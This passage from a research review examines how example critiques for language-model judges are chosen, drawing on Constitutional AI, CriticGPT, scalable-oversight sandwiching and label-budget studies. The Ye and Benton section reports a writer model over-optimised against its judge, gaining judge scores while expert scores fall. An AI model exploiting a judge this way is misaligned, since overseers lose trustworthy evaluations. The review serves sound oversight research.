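5. Fine-tune a model on the rewritten answers.

With 182,831 prompts and four revisions of each answer, this produced about 731,000 revisions.

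The model sometimes confused the two tasks and wrote a critique where it should have written a revision, or the reverse. Bai and colleagues dealt with this by adding worked examples of critiques and revisions to the prompt, all in the same format. The published prompt has five:

- A user wants to burn down a house for the insurance money, and the assistant explains how. The critique objects to the advice and to the late mention that arson is a crime.
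- A user asks whether consent to sex is necessary every time. The critique objects that the answer could be read as "not strictly".
- A user plans to set fire to a boss's car, and the assistant advises against it. The critique finds no fault, and the revision repeats the answer unchanged.
- A user insults poor people, and the assistant disagrees politely. Again the critique finds no fault and the answer stays the same.
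- A user asks about the orbit of Mercury. The critique concerns overconfidence, including a doubtful date and a theorem that is probably irrelevant.

Two of the five answers are therefore good, whereas GEMBA-MQM's three fixed demonstrations include no flawless translation. Good answers are useful here because the model critiques each answer several times, and the first revision usually removes most of the harm. In a published run about stealing from a grocery store, the second critique called the revised answer perfect. Even with these examples, the fourth critique needlessly objected that the answer might be too intense for young children, although no one had mentioned children.

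Bai and colleagues never state who wrote the five examples. They probably wrote the examples themselves, since they count their prompt examples as part of the human supervision and describe the reasoning examples for a later stage as hand-written. But a model could have drafted some of the text. The first critique contains the mistaken statement that arson "should be condoned". Such an error matters less because the model was supposed to learn what counts as harmful mainly from the principles.

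The critiques may not have mattered much, at least for large models. When Bai and colleagues had models revise their answers without a critique, small models produced more harmful revisions, but large models did about as well as they had with one. The largest model's critiques were often inaccurate or exaggerated, yet its revisions were still generally less harmful than the original answers. Better examples might therefore have improved the critiques without improving the training data much. The researchers don't report comparing different sets of examples. They expected that a few very good human demonstrations of this kind of reasoning could help, but left that for later work.

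### A pool of human critiques

Saunders and colleagues collected far more critiques than anyone could put in a prompt. They worked in rounds, because people can't critique a model's answers until the model exists:

1. Labelers wrote questions about short texts and answered them, and the researchers trained a model on the answers.
2. Labelers critiqued this model's answers to the questions and often rewrote them, and the researchers trained a new model on all the data so far.
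3. Labelers read 8 to 16 of the new model's critiques of an answer and marked which ones were helpful.

Each critique had to be specific and deal with a single problem. Labelers listed the most serious problems first and rated each on a four-level scale from minor to critical, with each level meant to be about twice as bad as the one below. For summaries, they sometimes also chose a category, such as missing or wrong information, and highlighted the relevant text.

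The released training and test sets contain 17,221 critiques of summaries on a given topic, 21,726 critiques of other summaries and answers, and 46,820 judgments of whether a critique was helpful. A developer could use the severities to sample a balanced set of demonstrations, much as AutoMQM did for translation. Labelers saw several answers to the same question, so a developer could match demonstrations by input, as Specialist does, and by rater if the records identify the labelers. The answers come from 2022 models, so their flaws may differ from those in current models' answers.

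Saunders and colleagues fine-tuned their critics on the whole training set rather than selecting examples for prompts. They used few-shot prompting only as a baseline, with a version of InstructGPT, an OpenAI model trained to follow instructions. People found the fine-tuned critic's comments helpful more often than those of the prompted models, but less often than comments by other people. Because the experiment compares training with prompting, it can't show which critiques would have made the best few-shot examples.

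### When a model writes better critiques

By 2024, human critiques of code were no longer clearly the best. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a GPT-4 model called CriticGPT to review programs, using people's ratings of its critiques. Raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones in 63% of cases on naturally occurring errors, and preferred CriticGPT's critiques more than 80% of the time on bugs inserted by people. ChatGPT, which had not been trained as a critic, also caught many more of the inserted bugs than the human reviewers did.

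The reviewers reported a median of five years' experience with Python, spent about 50 minutes on each critique, and could run the code. McAleese and colleagues think the human critiques fell short mainly because they contained fewer comments, then because reviewers lacked specialist knowledge, and finally because some bugs were very hard to spot. They also point out that the reviewers represent the contractors who supplied ChatGPT's training data, not the best people available.

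Some human critiques in a pool may still be worth keeping. With ties split evenly, the human critique won 37% of the comparisons on natural errors. Raters also judged the critiques as reviews, not as examples for another model. A critique that describes one serious bug and another that doesn't exist could be a useful review, but as an example it might teach the judge to raise false alarms.

Reviewers who started from CriticGPT's draft wrote more complete critiques than reviewers working without it. The assisted reviewers caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer that didn't exist. For code, a model's critique corrected by a person is therefore probably a better demonstration than one written by either alone, although the preference data don't test this.

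Human critiques remain useful when the developer wants a judge to apply a particular person's standard, because a model can't reproduce that person's preferences without evidence of them. Specialist's judge, for example, learned to mark translations much as one rater did. The case for human critiques is weaker when the judge has to decide whether a program works.

### Critiques that produce a training reward

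A judge has to be more reliable when another model is learning from its scores. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) tested this on two tasks with no simple way to check the result. Qwen3-8B wrote short stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for AI safety experiments. In each case, a second copy of the model judged the outputs, and the first learned from its scores.

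A stronger model acted as the "expert" and wrote the critiques for the judge's prompt. Claude Opus 4.1 critiqued the stories, and Opus 4.5 critiqued the plans. The expert wrote a detailed critique of an output and then scored that output from 0 to 100. The experiment imitates a situation in which good human feedback exists but costs too much to collect for every output.

Ye and Benton first trained the writers directly on the expert's scores. This raised the average score by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans, which served as the maximum possible gain. The table gives the share of that gain that training with the weaker judge achieved:

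| Information given to the judge | Stories | Plans |
|---|---|---|
| Grading instructions only | 8% | 39% |
| Five expert critiques, the same for every task | largely ineffective | largely ineffective |
| A rubric derived from expert critiques | up to 35% | about 35% |
| Separate expert critiques for each task | about 35% | no improvement |
| Fine-tuning on expert critiques | about 80% to 100% | 100% |

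Separate critiques for each task are a form of same-input matching, since the judge's prompt includes the expert's reviews of earlier stories on the same topic. They recovered about 14 of the 39 points for stories, which gives some support for Specialist's approach outside translation, but the gain did not carry over to the experiment plans. The comparison is also uneven, because Ye and Benton searched for the best prompts when testing shared critiques and rubrics but not when testing separate critiques.

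The judges failed mainly because the writer was over-optimised against them. As training went on, the judge's scores could keep rising while the expert's fell, because the writer had learned to get higher scores from the judge without writing better stories. A judge prompted with five critiques could agree well with the expert at the start and still be easy to exploit. Testing agreement on a fixed set of outputs is therefore not enough for a judge that will supply rewards.

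This experiment also isolated the choice of critiques. Ye and Benton took about 100 outputs and compared three ways of choosing which ones the judge would learn from:

- Choose outputs at random.
- Have the judge score each output ten times and choose those with the most variable scores, relative to their average.
- Choose outputs that the judge and the expert ranked most differently against other outputs for the same task.

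None of the rules improved the judge's agreement with the expert, either at the start or after training had changed the writer's outputs. Two prompts made from the same outputs differed more from each other than the rules did on average. It worked better to create 10 or 20 prompts, compare the resulting judgments with the expert's, and keep the best three prompts. But that comparison used 800 expert-scored stories or 960 scored plans, so a prompt with only a few critiques can still require a lot of expert work.

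The choice of human critiques may still matter despite this result. The expert was a model, the researchers ran each training method only once or twice, and none of the three rules matched critiques to the output under review. The rules also selected outputs that were hard to score. Two such stories could have the same weakness, so choosing both might add little.

The evidence that critiques contain more information than their scores was clearer. After every update, a judge fine-tuned only to predict the expert's score became unreliable within 200 training steps. A judge trained on the critiques without the scores did as well as one trained on both.

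### A budget for cheap and expensive labels

A developer can also save money by using cheaper judgments. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, studied how to divide a budget between a few good labels and many unreliable ones. They use "elicitation" to mean getting a model to use knowledge it already has. Their tasks called for one of two labels, such as right or wrong for an answer to a science question, so the study does not cover critiques.

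In the main comparison, a good label cost $1 and a cheap one $0.10, both in an invented currency. The good labels were the datasets' correct answers, and a small model supplied the cheap ones. Mallen and Belrose fine-tuned a larger model, Llama 3 8B, first on the cheap labels and then on the good ones. The best way to spend the money depended on the budget:

- With $64 or less, it was best to buy only cheap labels, because the money would buy too few good ones to train the model.
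- With $256 or $512, a mixture worked best. Many cheap labels taught the model most of the task, and the good ones then improved it.
- With $1,024 or more, it was best to buy only good labels.

These are averages over five tasks. The table covers three tasks and gives the percentage of correct answers with the best mixture for each budget:

| Method | $17 | $65 | $257 | $1,025 | $4,097 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
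| Fine-tuning | 60 | 70 | 77 | 82 | 87 |
| Fine-tuning with two examples in the prompt | 63 | 75 | 77 | 84 | 88 |
| Fine-tuning with good labels for uncertain cases | 60 | 70 | 79 | 82 | 87 |
| Examples in the prompt only | 58 | 58 | 58 | 58 | 58 |

Adding two labelled examples to the prompt during fine-tuning raised accuracy by up to 5 percentage points for the same budget. The gain was largest at a budget of $65 and disappeared at $257. Most of the average accuracies vary by 1 to 3 points between runs, so the smaller differences may be noise.

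With a budget of $257, the best mixture for ordinary fine-tuning was about 90% cheap labels, or roughly 1,200 cheap labels and 135 good ones. Using the good labels for the cases where the model was least certain added another 2 points at this budget and nothing at the other budgets.

Mallen and Belrose found that the number of examples in the prompt (2, 8 or 32) made little difference, as did whether their labels were cheap or high-quality. The quality of the labels used for fine-tuning mattered much more. They suggest that the examples in the prompt mainly make the task clearer to the model. The ORBIT translation judge had no fine-tuning to correct errors picked up from its demonstrations, and the quality of its example critiques did matter.

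A budget for critiques would also have to account for a different kind of error than a budget for labels. An unreliable source of labels may err in both directions, so some of its errors cancel out over many examples. A hurried critic mostly leaves flaws out, and collecting more critiques from the same source doesn't cancel that error.

### Flaws that people miss

The same problem arises with careful critics if they all overlook the same flaw, because a judge can learn from their critiques to overlook it too. Testing the judge against more of their critiques won't reveal the problem, because those critiques also omit the flaw.

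Suppose a batch of programs contains ten bugs and people find only six. The judge reports the same six when prompted with demonstration set A and all ten when prompted with set B, with no false alarms in either case.

| F1, counting bugs | Judge with A | Judge with B |
|---|---|---|
| Measured against the human critiques | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Measured against all ten bugs | 0.75 | 1.00 |

A developer who chooses demonstrations by their agreement with people will pick A, the worse set, and a more elaborate search would only make that choice more likely.

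Having more people review each output solves the problem only if they miss different things. In an experiment with deliberately misleading summaries, the labelers employed by Saunders and colleagues found the intended flaw 27% of the time, so a single labeler missed it 73% of the time. If misses were independent, the chance that *k* people all missed a flaw would be 0.73^*k*. The last column assumes instead that nobody can see half of the flaws and that each person finds the others 54% of the time:

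| People | Flaws missed by all, independent misses | Flaws missed by all, shared blind spots |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 73% |
| 3 | 39% | 55% |
| 10 | 4% | 50% |

With ten reviewers, the pool of critiques depends heavily on whether they miss the same flaws or different ones, though the two cases look identical with only one reviewer. Saunders and colleagues acknowledge that systematic misses would be especially harmful to their measurements. Reviewers probably miss some of the same flaws, since people hired for the same skills will often lack the same knowledge. The code reviewers studied by McAleese and colleagues sometimes didn't know the Python libraries that a program used.

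There is also direct evidence that outputs marked as flawless often aren't. Saunders and colleagues found that people working alone criticised 54% of a model's summaries, while people who also saw the model's critiques criticised 78%. In a pool of critiques written without help, 46 of every 100 summaries would therefore have been marked as flawless, and people with help would have criticised at least 24 of those 46. Many of the additional criticisms were minor, and some may have been wrong. CriticGPT also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated as flawless.

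CriticGPT's 63% figure provides little evidence about shared blind spots. The naturally occurring errors in that test came from answers that a human rater had already marked down for a clear problem, so the test excluded errors that no person had noticed.

The damage depends on how the developer uses the critiques. If a critic has the same blind spots as the evaluator, the evaluator gets no worse at finding those flaws but may become more confident. If a judge with those blind spots supplies rewards, the flaws can become more common, because the writing model isn't penalised for them and may be rewarded if they make an output more appealing. The over-optimisation in Ye and Benton's experiment shows how a model can exploit such differences between a judge and an expert.

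### Finding the missed flaws

One option is to have a model help people write the critiques. In the test with misleading summaries, labelers found 45% of the intended flaws when they saw a model's critiques, compared with 27% when they didn't. The writers of those summaries judged 71% of the assisted criticisms valid, compared with 73% of the unassisted ones, so the labelers were not just accepting whatever the model suggested.

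Even with the critic's help, people missed more than half of the intended flaws. The critic had learned from the same group of labelers, and Saunders and colleagues think it was unlikely to write a critique that none of them would have written. It could point out flaws that another labeler would have noticed, but it was poor at finding flaws that none of them could see. CriticGPT's training relied less on what reviewers noticed, because most of the programs it trained on contained a known bug.

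The contractors planted those bugs themselves. In one example, a function was supposed to make several separate lists, but the altered version put the same list in every position, so changing one would change them all. The contractor then described the bug as if they had found it in a code review. They also checked that a model critic missed it in at least one of three attempts, though McAleese and colleagues didn't strictly enforce this.

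A task, a program with a planted bug, and a critique by someone who knows what the bug is can together serve as a demonstration. They are even more useful as a test, because a developer can choose the demonstrations that help a judge find the most planted bugs, instead of those that make it agree best with reviewers. The test also needs programs without bugs, because otherwise a judge that reported bugs everywhere would get the highest score.

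Such a test needs a fair number of planted flaws. If a judge found 27% of 100 flaws with one set of demonstrations and 45% of 100 with another, the standard error of the difference would be about 7 points. The 18-point gap would be fairly convincing, but a 5-point gap would not.

Planted flaws also differ from natural ones. The bugs planted in the CriticGPT study were more serious on average and harder for people to spot than the errors that raters had already caught in ChatGPT's answers. A judge could become good at finding planted flaws and still miss ordinary mistakes. Someone also has to think of a flaw before planting it, so the test will not include kinds of error that nobody knows about.

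Experts can look for errors that other people would not notice or think to plant. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes a test called sandwiching, in which a model knows more than the non-experts who supervise it but less than a group of experts. The non-experts try to get reliable work from the model without help from the experts, who check the result only at the end.

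To test critique demonstrations this way, a developer would have non-experts write a pool of critiques, with or without a model's help, and choose a set for the judge's prompt. Experts would then critique a separate batch of outputs. If the judge agreed with the non-experts but missed what the experts found, the developer would know that it had picked up a blind spot from the pool. The developer would have to keep the experts' critiques out of the pool until the test was over, since adding them earlier would hide the blind spot.

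Bowman and colleagues had participants answer multiple-choice questions with help from a chatbot, and did not test critiques. Existing answer keys took the place of experts. Five people worked on exam questions, and five on questions about a long story that they had only five minutes to read. The researchers excluded one person from each group who did far better than the rest without help and so hardly counted as a non-expert. With the chatbot, the others scored about 10 percentage points higher than the chatbot alone, and up to 36 points higher than they had without it. People working with an unreliable model can therefore do better than either could alone, at least when each question has a known answer.

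Ye and Benton also describe their experiment as sandwiching, but they put their expert's critiques directly into the judge's prompt. Their results therefore can't show what happens when the people writing the example critiques miss something an expert would see.
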